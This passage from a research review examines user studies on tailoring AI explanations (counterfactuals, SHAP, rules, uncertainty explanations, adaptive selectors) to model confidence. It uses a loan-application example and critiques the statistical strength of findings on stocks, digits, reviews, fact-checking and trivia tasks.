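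Their counterfactuals have a more basic problem. A counterfactual should change the prediction, but their definition requires only that the training case belong to another class. The woman's nearest match must have repaid, but the model may still predict that this person would default. Suppose 58% of the applicants in her region default and the outcomes are thoroughly mixed. By a simple calculation, a model that takes a vote among the seven nearest files, including the person's own, would predict default for about half of the people who repaid. The system might therefore tell her that she would have got the loan if she had been more like somebody the model would also refuse. This problem is worst where outcomes are mixed, which is where the rule calls for counterfactuals.

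*Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) takes almost the opposite approach. It looks for counterfactuals with low uncertainty of both kinds, on the grounds that low epistemic uncertainty makes them realistic and low aleatoric uncertainty makes them unambiguous. This would compare the woman with an applicant who clearly qualifies, even one much less like her. An applicant who wants to be fairly sure of approval next time might well prefer this, but the nearest applicant who repaid is more useful to an officer who wants to know how close the decision was.

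### Whether people would accept these explanations more readily

Zhu and colleagues argue that high aleatoric uncertainty makes counterfactuals more attainable, and write that this means "hopefully a higher user acceptability", but they did not ask anyone to rate an explanation. As of December 2026, there appears to be no later version of the paper and no published test of the whole rule with users.

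Their measure of distance is a doubtful stand-in for what people can do, because it treats all inputs as equally important and equally easy to change. If the woman's nearest match differs only in being five years older, the distance may be very short, but she can't act on the comparison.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) checked whether people prefer counterfactuals that are close to the original case. They had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals for predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The ratings covered accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Across all 85, the distance between the case and its counterfactual had almost no correlation with the combined rating (between -0.1 and 0.1).

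The pattern also differed between topics. For heart disease, distance had no significant relationship with any rating. For mushrooms, several measures, including distance, had moderate to strong negative correlations with satisfaction. Liedeker and colleagues interpret this as a preference for smaller changes. But their scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so unless they reversed the scores before the analysis, people preferred larger changes. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. Even so, it gives little reason to expect people to like a counterfactual more because it is close.

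Zhu and colleagues choose counterfactuals from the training data so that they are always realistic. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether this restriction helps users. Participants played a game where they fed plants to a pack of aliens without knowing which plants were nutritious. The pack grew or shrank depending on their choices. After every second round, a counterfactual showed them which combination of plants would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw only counterfactuals from the training data.

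Kuhl and colleagues expected the realistic counterfactuals to work better, but among the 74 players analyzed, those who saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two of the twelve rounds. This is another case in which people did better with one explanation without liking it more, since the two groups found their explanations about equally helpful, with average ratings of 3.70 for the closest counterfactuals and 3.64 for the realistic ones.

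The result may not apply to loans. The players knew nothing about what aliens eat, so they couldn't benefit from realism, whereas a loan officer knows what a normal applicant looks like. But the result means a designer can't assume counterfactuals from the training data are better for users.

The rule also ignores the decision's outcome and the user's role, which both affect the kind of explanation people prefer. An approved applicant in a mixed region would get a counterfactual, although people seldom choose one after good news. The applicant and the loan officer would always get the same kind of explanation, since the uncertainty is the same for both. A further step could account for users' preferences, but then the kind of uncertainty would no longer determine the choice by itself.

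### Moving importance away from uncertain inputs

A system can also respond to uncertainty by keeping the same kind of explanation and changing its content. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) did this for uncertainty in the inputs, such as when a sensor may be slightly off or an applicant may have guessed her income. This uncertainty concerns errors in the facts of one case, unlike the epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty in Zhu and colleagues' rule.

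Wang and colleagues tried two approaches. One shows the uncertainty, by adding a range to each input's importance. The other suppresses it, by moving importance from the uncertain inputs to the reliable ones. They did this by adding a penalty to the calculation that LIME uses to fit its simple linear model:

penalty = λ × the sum of (σ × *w*)² over all inputs

Here *w* is the weight of an input, σ is the uncertainty in its value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty doesn't limit the weight of an input whose value is exact. It shrinks the weight of an uncertain input, so the simple model relies more on other inputs.

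In one example, a model rated a wine on its chemical properties, but the alcohol reading could be off by one percentage point. Suppression reduced alcohol's contribution to the score from +2.5 to +1.3. The contribution of sulphur dioxide, a preservative with an exact reading, rose from 0.9 to 1.4.

They tested the explanations in an online experiment, with 131 people in the analysis. Participants played quality inspectors who accepted or rejected wines with the help of the model's score. Each person used two of five versions of the system, with 15 wines for each version. Compared with ordinary feature importance, suppression had these effects:

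- Trust rose from 1.35 to 1.92, on a scale where 1 meant "slightly agree" and 2 meant "agree".
- Helpfulness rose from 1.86 to 2.26 on the same scale.
- Correct decisions rose from 12.6 to about 13.9 out of 15.

Showing the uncertainty without suppressing it didn't significantly change any of these, but people took 18.3 seconds per wine instead of 15.3. When the system suppressed the uncertainty and showed what remained, trust and helpfulness were about as high as with suppression alone, and people took no longer than with ordinary feature importance. The paper's text reports that suppression significantly increased correct decisions, but a summary table lists no difference.

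These results give some support to the idea that people prefer explanations that are less sensitive to small errors. But the participants saw only smaller uncertainty figures, not how stable the explanations were. Several people in a separate set of interviews gave the smaller figures as the reason for their greater trust. One of them thought suppression would make the system more accurate, although the model and the chemical readings hadn't changed.

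The gain in correct decisions is even harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues chose only wines that the system was right to accept or reject. Following the system more closely was therefore bound to improve decisions, and overreliance was impossible. If the system had been wrong about some wines, the extra trust might have led to more mistakes.

Suppression can also make an explanation less faithful to the model. If the woman's income is uncertain, the explanation would show it as less important, but the model would still have used the figure in full to predict that she would not repay. The officer might then not check her income, even though a different figure could have changed the prediction. Participants in the wine experiment could at least switch to the original explanation and compare the two. Wang and colleagues also propose training the model itself to rely less on uncertain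 inputs, so that its explanation would still be accurate, but they tested this only in simulations.

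## Experiments that vary the explanation and the confidence together

Nobody has tested Zhu and colleagues' whole rule with users, but a few experiments have varied both the explanation people saw and the model's confidence. These experiments can show whether a particular kind of explanation works better when confidence is low.

### Buying and selling stocks

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, asked 184 people to trade stocks with the help of an AI. About half had never traded and the rest had little experience. Each person made four decisions about four companies, and earned an extra 50p for each correct one. The AI predicted whether a stock's price would be higher or lower a week later. Participants saw a chart with five indicators, the AI's prediction and its confidence. In three of the four decisions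 they also saw an explanation, of a different kind each time:

- Examples: the three most similar days in the stock's past, with the AI's prediction for each.
- SHAP: the five indicators, colored red if they pushed the prediction towards a rise and blue if they pushed it towards a fall.
- Rule: the values the indicators had to be above or below for the AI to make this prediction.

The model was right for about 71% of its test cases. The AI's confidence was either low (12% to 55%) or high (75% to 90%). Cau and colleagues calculated this confidence from epistemic uncertainty alone, so the study is relevant to withholding explanations when data are scarce, but not to using counterfactuals when outcomes are mixed. Mixed outcomes are probably the bigger problem with stocks, because two days can look the same and the price can easily rise after one and fall after the other.

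The analysis covers 734 decisions. The table shows how many were correct. Cau and colleagues give the figures with a decimal place, and the others are estimates from their regression results:

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 52.4% | about 37% |
| Examples | about 48% | 43.0% |
| SHAP | about 38% | 52.5% |
| Rule | about 41% | 50.5% |

People did best without an explanation when the AI's confidence was low, and best with SHAP or a rule when it was high. This looks like the reversal that would justify different explanations for different cases. Compared with no explanation, both SHAP (p = 0.006) and rules (p = 0.021) interacted significantly with confidence. Cau and colleagues therefore advise designers to show explanations when the AI is confident and leave them out when it is not.

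The results don't fully support the advice to leave them out. At low confidence, SHAP lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points and rules by about 11, but neither difference is significant (p = 0.068 and p = 0.135). The difference for examples is small (p = 0.60). Cau and colleagues also had no particular expectations about low confidence before the study, so they noticed this part of the pattern afterwards.

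The gains at high confidence are not very impressive either. SHAP and rules look good there mainly because people without an explanation were right only 37% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. The best result in the table is 52.5%. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, SHAP's advantage over no explanation at high confidence is just significant (p = 0.04), while the advantage of rules is not (p = 0.08).

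Cau and colleagues had predicted that SHAP and rules would beat examples at high confidence. SHAP did so by 9.5 percentage points and rules by 7.5. But each of the percentages compared comes from only about 90 decisions, and a gap as large as 9.5 points would appear by chance about one time in five.

The same regression approach shows how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Apart from four figures that Cau and colleagues report, these are again estimates:

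| | Low confidence, AI right | Low confidence, AI wrong | High confidence, AI right | High confidence, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 46% | 37% | 39% | 63% |
| Examples | 46% | 48% | 39% | 53% |
| SHAP | 33% | 52% | 46% | 41% |
| Rule | 39% | 55% | 55% | 54% |

In Cau and colleagues' study, people who saw a rule accepted 55% of the AI's confident predictions that were right and 54% of those that were wrong, so they could hardly tell them apart. People who saw a SHAP explanation did a little better, accepting 46% and 41%. Cau and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both types of explanation are suitable for producing appropriate trust in a confident AI, meaning that people accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. The explanations look helpful because people without one accepted far more of the wrong predictions than of the right ones when the AI was confident.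 There is no obvious reason for that, and with fewer than 50 decisions behind each figure, it may be partly luck.

At low confidence, SHAP and rules seem to have increased overreliance, from 37% of wrong predictions to more than half. This would fit the idea that explanations of poorly supported predictions mislead people, but these differences are not significant either.

Participants also ranked the information by how much it had helped them. They ranked the explanation last at both levels of confidence. They ranked the chart first when confidence was low, and the chart and the AI's prediction about equally when it was high.

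### Handwritten digits and online reviews

Cau and colleagues also ran two larger experiments on easier tasks. In one, 659 people each identified one handwritten digit. In the other, 665 people each judged whether one online review was good, average or bad. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and most people also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The first kind again showed three similar examples. The second highlighted the parts of the image or the words in the review that had influenced the AI. The third gave reasons, either in a sentence about the digit or in a list of words that counted for and against each possible rating of the review.

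Again, predictions counted as sure or unsure based only on their epistemic uncertainty. But participants saw no confidence number, so they could learn the AI's level of confidence only from the prediction and the explanation.

The next table compares the results with those for stocks. It shows the odds of a correct decision with each explanation, divided by the odds without one, as calculated from the published regressions. A number above 1 means that people did better with the explanation:

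| Task | Explanation | AI unsure | AI sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Examples | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Stocks | SHAP | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Stocks | Rule | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Digits | Examples | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Digits | Highlighted areas | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Digits | Reasons in a sentence | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Reviews | Examples | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Reviews | Highlighted words | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Reviews | Words for and against | 1.0 | 1.0 |

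The digit results are almost the opposite of the stock results. Examples and reasons were associated with better decisions when the AI was unsure, and with much worse ones when it was sure. The interaction is highly significant for both (p < 0.001). The reviews show no significant interaction with accuracy. A designer who followed the stock results would withhold explanations when the AI was unsure, but one who followed the digit results would withhold most of them when it was sure.

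The tasks differ in many ways that could explain this. Nearly everyone can read a digit, while hardly any of the traders could read the indicators. The stock traders also saw a confidence number. But the digit experiment has a flaw that could have produced its pattern without any real interaction. Cau and colleagues used 24 images, with a different eight for each kind of explanation, so people who saw examples saw different images from people who saw highlighted areas. The group without an explanation saw a random selection from all 24.

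Examples did harm mainly when the AI was confident but wrong, and only two of the digit images with examples were of this type. If those two images were unusually misleading, examples would look harmful even if they had no effect. The researchers chose the reviews in the same way. The stock study is better in this respect because the researchers randomly assigned explanation types to cases.

The results for agreement are more consistent. When the AI's confidence was low, highlighting multiplied the odds that people agreed with it by about five, for both digits and reviews. When its confidence was high, highlighting reduced those odds by about 70% for digits and 60% for reviews. This is the reverse of what a designer would want. Cau and colleagues can't explain it and call for more research. Chance is a less likely explanation because the pattern appeared in both tasks, but both have the same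 problem with the choice of cases.

When Cau and colleagues asked people who had seen an explanation how confident the AI was, 84% answered "very confident" for digits the AI predicted with high confidence, and 78% did for digits it predicted with low confidence. For reviews, the figures were 86% and 78%. An explanation alone therefore gives users very little idea of how uncertain a prediction is, and people were clearly not responding to uncertainty they had noticed.

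Cau and colleagues suggest using results like these to influence how often users agree with the AI. The designer would first measure how accurate the model is when its confidence is high and when it is low. The system would then show explanations that encourage agreement where the model is usually right, and explanations that discourage it where the model is often wrong. For example, if a model that reads digits is confident and accurate, the system could show similar examples or no explanation.

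This rule also adapts explanations to uncertainty, but it aims to get users to accept predictions, whereas Zhu and colleagues want explanations that are stable and relevant to the case. It could improve decisions on average. But a loan officer who had correctly spotted a mistake would get an explanation the system chose because it tends to persuade people, and he might reasonably object if he found out.

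### Loans and people who enjoy thinking

The loan study by Cau and Spano comes closest to the case of the woman and her roof. Its participants practised on eight loan applications and then decided another eight. Some worked without AI, some saw only the AI's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Half of the predictions had high confidence and half had low.

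High confidence made people significantly more likely to follow the AI and made the decisions feel easier. Feature importance did not give the best accuracy, although Cau and Spano had expected it to. Counterfactuals raised accuracy, and when the AI was right, they also made people more willing to follow it and made the task feel easier.

This was the first of these experiments to include counterfactuals, and it could have shown whether they help more when the model is unsure. However, the planned analysis tested the effects of explanation and confidence separately, not their interaction. The counterfactuals' success is therefore a reason to consider them for loan decisions in general, but not to reserve them for uncertain ones. The confidence score also came from epistemic uncertainty, so even testing for an interaction would not have tested the link with aleatoric uncertainty that Zhu and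 colleagues propose.

Cau and Spano also asked whether the best support depends on the user. They measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, with a six-question scale and split participants at the median into a high and a low group. They expected the high group to pay more attention to explanations, make better use of them and find the task easier, and the low group to look at the AI's prediction and confidence instead.

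None of this happened. Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important, then the explanation, and then the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. The groups did not differ significantly in their own accuracy or their ratings of difficulty. Splitting people at the median treats somebody just above it like somebody at the top, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the study gives a bank no reason to provide its more thoughtful loan officers with a different kind of explanation.

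The rankings also differ from those in the stock study, where people ranked the explanation below the AI's prediction. Perhaps people find an explanation about income and credit history easier to follow than one about stock indicators.

### Explaining why the model is unsure

All these explanations give reasons for the prediction, but a system could instead explain why the prediction is uncertain. For the woman's loan, it might show the officer that her income is typical of people who repay, while her new job is typical of people who don't.

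Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method of this kind called CLUE. It explains why a language model is unsure whether a claim is true, given two or three passages of evidence. It works like this:

1. The model reads the claim and the evidence and gives a probability to each possible verdict: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. CLUE measures the uncertainty as the entropy of these probabilities, as in Zhu and colleagues' ensemble estimate.
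2. CLUE looks at the model's attention weights, which are numbers that describe how strongly the model connects each word with the others. It uses them to find pairs of phrases from different texts that the model connects strongly, such as a phrase in the claim and one in the evidence.
3. A language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The three most important pairs go into a prompt, which asks the original model for its verdict and for an explanation of how each pair affects its certainty.

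CLUE measures uncertainty as the entropy of a single model's probabilities. This is the model's total uncertainty, so CLUE can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Its explanation covers only agreement and conflict in the evidence, so if the model's uncertainty comes from gaps in its knowledge of the subject, the user will still read about conflicting phrases. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty can have other sources, including missing evidence and such gaps in knowledge.

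They tested whether the explanations reflect what makes the model unsure. They added a random word to the claim or evidence, measured how much the uncertainty changed, and checked whether the explanation mentioned the word. Faithful explanations should mention the word more often when it has a larger effect on the uncertainty. With ordinary prompting, the correlation between mentions and changes in uncertainty was slightly negative in every test. With CLUE it was positive but weak, never higher than about 0.10.

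Twelve people also ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, two from versions of CLUE and one from ordinary prompting. Random rankings would have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. The participants put one first for helpfulness 73% of the time, compared with 28% for ordinary prompting, and first for overall quality 68% of the time. The rankings are therefore weak evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations.

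### Checking facts with a language model

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used CLUE in an experiment with 208 people. Participants imagined that their job was to publish fact-checks. For each of eight claims, they saw a language model's verdict and its certainty, and could open the two pieces of evidence behind it. They had five minutes to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. One group got an explanation of the uncertainty, another got an explanation of the verdict, and a control group got only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty.

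The researchers made the verdict explanations by giving the model three worked examples and asking it to justify its verdict with the evidence. They used CLUE to make the uncertainty explanations. They then lightly edited both kinds so that the explanations of each claim had the same length and structure and contained the intended information.

One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model classified this as false with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation said that the claim came from a misrepresented quotation, and that a windmill on a good site can generate that much energy in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation was much harder to follow. It said that a headline in the evidence made the model more certain because it contradicted the claim, but that part of the same headline and another short phrase made the model less certain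 because they agreed with the claim. That part of the headline agrees with the claim only if you ignore the word "didn't", because the headline was about a professor who didn't say that windmills never recover the energy used to build them. One participant in this group called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

The 31% is also confusing. Like the low scores in the loan study, it can't be the chance that the prediction is right, because the most likely of three verdicts always has at least a 33% chance.

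These are the main results. The first two rows show how often people used the prediction, and the last two show how useful they found the explanation on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used prediction, high certainty | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 62.6% |
| Used prediction, low certainty | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% | 46.5% |
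| Usefulness, high certainty | 5.15 | 5.43 | 5.07 | 5.22 |
| Usefulness, low certainty | 4.81 | 4.80 | 4.33 | 4.65 |

People used the prediction significantly more often when the AI was more certain. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, and its interaction with certainty was not significant either (p = 0.75). Greater certainty increased use of the prediction by 21 percentage points without an explanation and by 12 points with the uncertainty explanation. This difference may be real, since an experiment with about 70 people in each group and four claims at each level of certainty could easily miss a difference of 10 points.

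When the model's certainty was low, people rated an explanation of the uncertainty as useful as an explanation of the verdict, to within a hundredth of a point. When certainty was high, they rated it somewhat less useful. Based on these ratings, a designer has no reason to switch from explaining the verdict to explaining the uncertainty when the model becomes unsure, even though that is when an explanation of the uncertainty should be most useful.

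The control group's ratings show a problem with asking people how useful an explanation is. This group saw the same kind of sentence every time, with only the verdict and the number changing, but rated it 0.74 points higher when certainty was high. People may rate an explanation lower because they are disappointed with an uncertain prediction. If so, low ratings for uncertain cases don't mean that the system should have used another kind of explanation.

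Warren and colleagues also asked people after the task how helpful the explanations had been for judging the system's reliability. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated uncertainty explanations 3.80 and verdict explanations 3.88, both significantly higher than the 3.32 they gave the control sentence. So people liked having an explanation, but it didn't make them accept more predictions. Sun and colleagues correctly cite the experiment as evidence that people find uncertainty explanations more helpful than a verdict and a number alone, but people found ordinary verdict explanations at least as helpful.

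The evidence seems to have mattered more than either explanation. People said they used it in 68% of their decisions, compared with 52% for the explanation and 31% for the AI's certainty. They used 73% of the correct predictions and only 36% of the incorrect ones, which is far better than the stock traders did. In the control group, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given explanations. Some people evidently read the explanation instead of the evidence. This didn't measurably harm their judgment, but the documents were short, and a misleading explanation of a long document would be harder to notice.

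The effect of certainty is also less clear than it seems, because only four claims had high certainty and four had low. The model is likely to be more certain when the evidence is clear, and clear evidence would also make people more willing to use the prediction. They might have done so without looking at the certainty number. To measure the number's effect separately, an experiment would have to show some people the same claim and evidence with a different number.

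The experiment measured willingness to use a prediction better than it measured decision quality. Choosing to do more research on a correct verdict wasn't a mistake, since checking may be sensible when the AI reports 31% certainty. The experiment also used a fairly small language model from 2024, whose explanations may be clumsier than those of current models.

The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the paper that reports this fact-checking experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

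### Counterfactuals about the confidence

A counterfactual can also explain a prediction's uncertainty by telling the loan officer what would change the model's confidence. For example, the confidence might have been 80% instead of 58% if the applicant had missed three card payments instead of one.

*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) proposes two ways of presenting counterfactual explanations of a model's confidence, as examples or visually. In an experiment, these explanations improved users' understanding of the model and their trust in it. An earlier version, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), reports two experiments in which the visual form produced more trust and satisfaction than examples in one subject area but not in the other. There was no evidence that the visual form was easier to understand.

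This is the closest thing to a test of counterfactuals for uncertain predictions, and it is encouraging that people understood the model better. But these findings concern the explanation's overall effect, whereas Zhu and colleagues' rule requires counterfactuals to do better than feature importance specifically when outcomes are mixed. More trust isn't necessarily an improvement either. If an explanation helps the officer see why the model is only 58% confident, he should perhaps trust that prediction less. The researchers left the question of whether the explanations improve decisions to future work.

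Counterfactuals about confidence might suit the officer better than the applicant. The officer could use the example above to see that the applicant's payment record is only slightly bad. The applicant wants a loan, so she has no interest in making the model more confident that she won't repay.

### When high confidence doesn't mean a better prediction

The stock, digit, review and fact-checking experiments share a limitation. The AI's predictions were right half the time whether it was confident or unsure, so paying careful attention to its confidence did not improve a participant's chance of making a correct decision.

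In the main session of the loan study, the AI was right about two of the four loans with high confidence and three of the four with low confidence. Someone who accepted the high-confidence predictions and rejected the others would have made three correct decisions out of eight, and doing the opposite would have given five. So when high confidence made people follow the AI more, it led them towards the less accurate predictions.

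Wrong predictions with high confidence are rare in a good system, so a random sample of cases might contain too few of them to measure overreliance. Researchers balance the cases to avoid this problem. If confident predictions were nearly always right, people might also accept them because they could see that the answers were correct, regardless of the stated confidence, and balancing the cases rules out that explanation.

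The cost is that accuracy in the experiment may say little about accuracy in real use. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 80% of predictions instead of 60%, whether or not the predictions are right. This is how many decisions would be correct:

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right half the time | 50% | 50% |
| AI right 90% of the time | 58% | 74% |

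The explanation appears useless in a balanced experiment, but it adds 16 percentage points when the model is usually right. This is because it makes people accept the model's predictions more often, even though it doesn't help them judge any individual prediction.

In the digit experiment, the model read about 99% of its test images correctly, but participants saw it fail half the time. Examples made participants agree with the model more, and their accuracy fell when it was confident but wrong. With a typical sample of images, nearly all the extra agreement would have been with correct predictions. Cau and colleagues acknowledge that the harm would be infrequent if the model were accurate enough. The advice to avoid examples when the model is confident could therefore be wrong for the model they tested.

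The balance also makes "overreliance" a slightly unfair description of what participants did. A trader who saw 85% confidence had good reason to think the prediction was probably right. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to adjust to misleading confidence over 50 trials with feedback, but participants in these experiments judged only one to eight predictions in the main task, so they had little chance of discovering that the stated confidence was uninformative.

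Balanced cases are less of a problem for testing whether explanations should be withheld when data are scarce. If unsure predictions are right as often as confident ones, a drop in accuracy when people see an explanation can't be due to worse predictions. The explanations may instead be weaker or more confusing, as Zhu and colleagues expect when the model has little data. The stock study found such a drop, but it wasn't significant, and participants also saw a low confidence number that could have affected how they read the explanation.

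## Interfaces that change the explanation from case to case

Cau and colleagues based their advice about switching explanations on experiments in which no system switched them. Other researchers have built systems that choose the explanation case by case and have tested them with users. Such a system can change the explanation based on the model's confidence, the user's past results or trust, the situation, or the task.

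### A second argument when the AI is unsure

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used the AI's confidence as the signal for changing the explanation. In a pilot study, 150 people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. All saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw the words supporting that answer highlighted. People with these highlights did slightly better than people without them when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong. The effect was weaker when the system also highlighted words supporting the opposite answer, presumably because people then considered both answers.

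Bansal and colleagues therefore combined the two designs. When the AI's confidence was above a threshold, the system explained only the AI's answer. Below the threshold, it also explained the next most likely answer. The AI was 58% confident in its prediction for the roof loan, so the officer would see reasons to expect a default and reasons to expect repayment.

The main experiment covered beer reviews, book reviews and questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. About 100 people took part in each condition, and each judged 50 reviews or 20 law questions. For the reviews, the threshold was the AI's median confidence (89.2% for beer and 88.9% for books), so half the reviews came with one argument and half with two. The explanations for the reviews came either from LIME or from a researcher, who picked out a convincing phrase for each side. For the law questions, a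 researcher wrote all the explanations using a preparation book.

In most earlier studies, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so they could do best by always following it. Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. This allowed people and the AI to correct each other's mistakes. When shown only the AI's answer and confidence, people judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people without it.

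Adaptive explanations did not significantly improve on this (p = 0.31 for beer, 0.28 for books and 0.87 for law). Neither did explaining only the AI's answer in every case.

As intended, people with adaptive explanations agreed with the AI less often on low-confidence cases than people who always saw an argument only for the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and offer two reasons why decisions didn't improve. When confidence was high, people still had to spot the AI's occasional mistakes, and they may have needed other help to do so. When confidence was low, people had to doubt the AI and also solve the problem correctly themselves.

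Confident mistakes can't have mattered much for the reviews. Above the threshold, the AI was wrong about only one of the 25 reviews in each task, so catching every confident mistake would have raised accuracy by just two percentage points. Below the threshold, it was wrong about seven and right about the other 18. Since a review is either positive or negative, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one, but it is hard to reject the seven wrong answers without also rejecting many of the right ones.

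The adaptive explanations may also have added little because people could already use the confidence number to decide when to accept the AI's answer. Someone who accepted all 25 confident answers about beer and judged the other reviews as accurately as unassisted people did on average would get 89% right, the same as the group that saw only the AI's answer and confidence. This comparison is rough because the low-confidence reviews were probably harder than average for people too. But some participants described such a strategy. In a sample of survey answers, 90 people said they used the confidence number, and 24 of them had a cut-off above which they were more likely to accept the AI's answer.

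People nevertheless liked the adaptive explanations when an expert had written them. The table shows how many said that the AI's help was useful:

| Task | Confidence only | Expert-written adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 57% | 70% |
| Book reviews | 49% | 65% |
| Law questions | 45% | 63% |

Participants were also more likely to find the adaptive explanations useful when experts wrote them than when LIME generated them (53% versus 38% for beer, and 50% versus 40% for books). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sources (p = 0.19 and 0.43). Bansal and colleagues had not planned to analyse the ratings and did not test them for significance, but the differences are consistent across tasks. Better-written explanations may therefore be more acceptable to users without improving their decisions.

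*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also tests two-answer support, using 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The support raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, when it was wrong. The paper interprets the gap as overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people did no worse with the support than without it. Low confidence was a much stronger sign of error here than in the review tasks, because the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions.

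### Learning from a player's results

A designer who sets a confidence threshold has to guess which explanation will help above it and which will help below it. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, built a system that learns which explanations help from each user's results. They tested it on Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first. Players try to answer before their opponents, earning ten points for a right answer and losing five for a wrong one.

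An AI suggested an answer and updated it every four words. The interface could add five kinds of support:

- the AI's five leading answers, with its confidence in each
- four similar questions from the training data
- highlights on the important words in the question
- highlights on the same words in the similar questions
- a color that showed whether to answer now or wait

Before each question, a program called the selector chose one of 20 possible combinations of explanations, including the option of showing none. Its inputs described the AI's current prediction (such as the gap in confidence between the leading answers), the player (such as their accuracy and how early they usually answered) and the explanations (such as the share of words highlighted). It also used a numerical representation of the question's text.

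The selector chose combinations to maximize "expected wins", a score based on how likely an answer is to beat an opponent. A correct answer counts as 0.3 wins halfway through the question but only 0.05 at the end. To learn which combinations help, the selector had to test some that might not. Feng and Boyd-Graber handled this trade-off with a standard method that predicts the score for each combination and adds a bonus where the prediction is uncertain. The selector therefore tested unfamiliar combinations early on and used proven ones more later.

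Twenty trivia experts played 144 questions against each other, and 20 Mechanical Turk crowdworkers each played 60 questions alone. Experts with selected explanations scored higher than the AI playing by itself and higher than experts who saw every explanation, and their lead over those experts grew during the game. Crowdworkers with no explanations did much worse than the AI. With selected explanations they did about as well as the AI, but only slightly better than crowdworkers who saw every explanation.

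These results are promising but fragile. Feng and Boyd-Graber divided the 20 crowdworkers among five conditions, about four in each, so one unusually good player could change the order of the conditions. They also present the results as curves without significance tests.

It's also unclear whether changing the explanation from question to question was what helped. For experts, the selector's ranking eventually stabilized, with highlights on the question first, similar questions second and alternative answers third. Players may have done well simply because they saw less unhelpful material. A group that always saw only the question highlights would have tested this, but there wasn't one.

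The selector needed about 60 questions to reach that preference. At first it chose the list of alternative answers most often, possibly because new players found it easiest to understand. The crowdworkers' game ended after 60 questions, which may be why selecting explanations for them helped so little. A loan officer sees plenty of files, but finding out late whether loans were repaid would slow both the officer's learning and the selector's.

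### Predicting how the user will react

Another way to choose an explanation is to learn from earlier users how people react to each piece of information. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for two tasks in *From Text to Trust*. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They saw a recommendation from a model that was right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending.

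The language model GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person might have influenced the recommendation. For example, it wrote that ten years of education made a high income less likely. GPT-4 had no access to the workings of the model that made the recommendation, so its analyses gave plausible reasons rather than true explanations of the prediction.

In a first experiment, with 134 people for income and 150 for reoffending, the analyses made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. This was true whether people saw them all at once or one at a time in random order. Li and colleagues then built a system to choose which analyses to show. It works in three steps:

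1. The system estimates what the person would decide alone and combines this with the model's recommendation to get a target decision, which should be right more often than either.
2. It predicts how each analysis would change the person's chance of making the target decision, using a model of how earlier participants had reacted.
3. It shows the analysis that starts the most promising sequence, updates its predictions after the person agrees or disagrees with it, and stops when no further analysis is likely to help.

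The immediate value of an analysis is:

gain = log(chance of the target decision after the analysis / chance before it)

If an analysis would raise the chance from 50% to 60%, the gain is log(1.2), or about 0.18. The system adds the largest expected gain from later analyses, so it can plan several steps ahead.

A second experiment had 447 participants in the income task and 397 in the reoffending task. People who saw the chosen analyses were significantly more accurate than people who saw them in random order or in order of importance according to LIME. In the income task, they were also significantly more accurate than people who saw no analyses, but the paper lists no such gain for reoffending. In both tasks, overreliance was significantly lower with the chosen analyses than with any other way of presenting them, and lower than with no analyses. People also needed fewer analyses when these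 were chosen for them, about three per decision instead of nearly five in the income task.

In another experiment by Li and colleagues, everyone saw about the same number of analyses, and the chosen analyses still led to better decisions. The shorter sequences therefore weren't the reason for the improvement.

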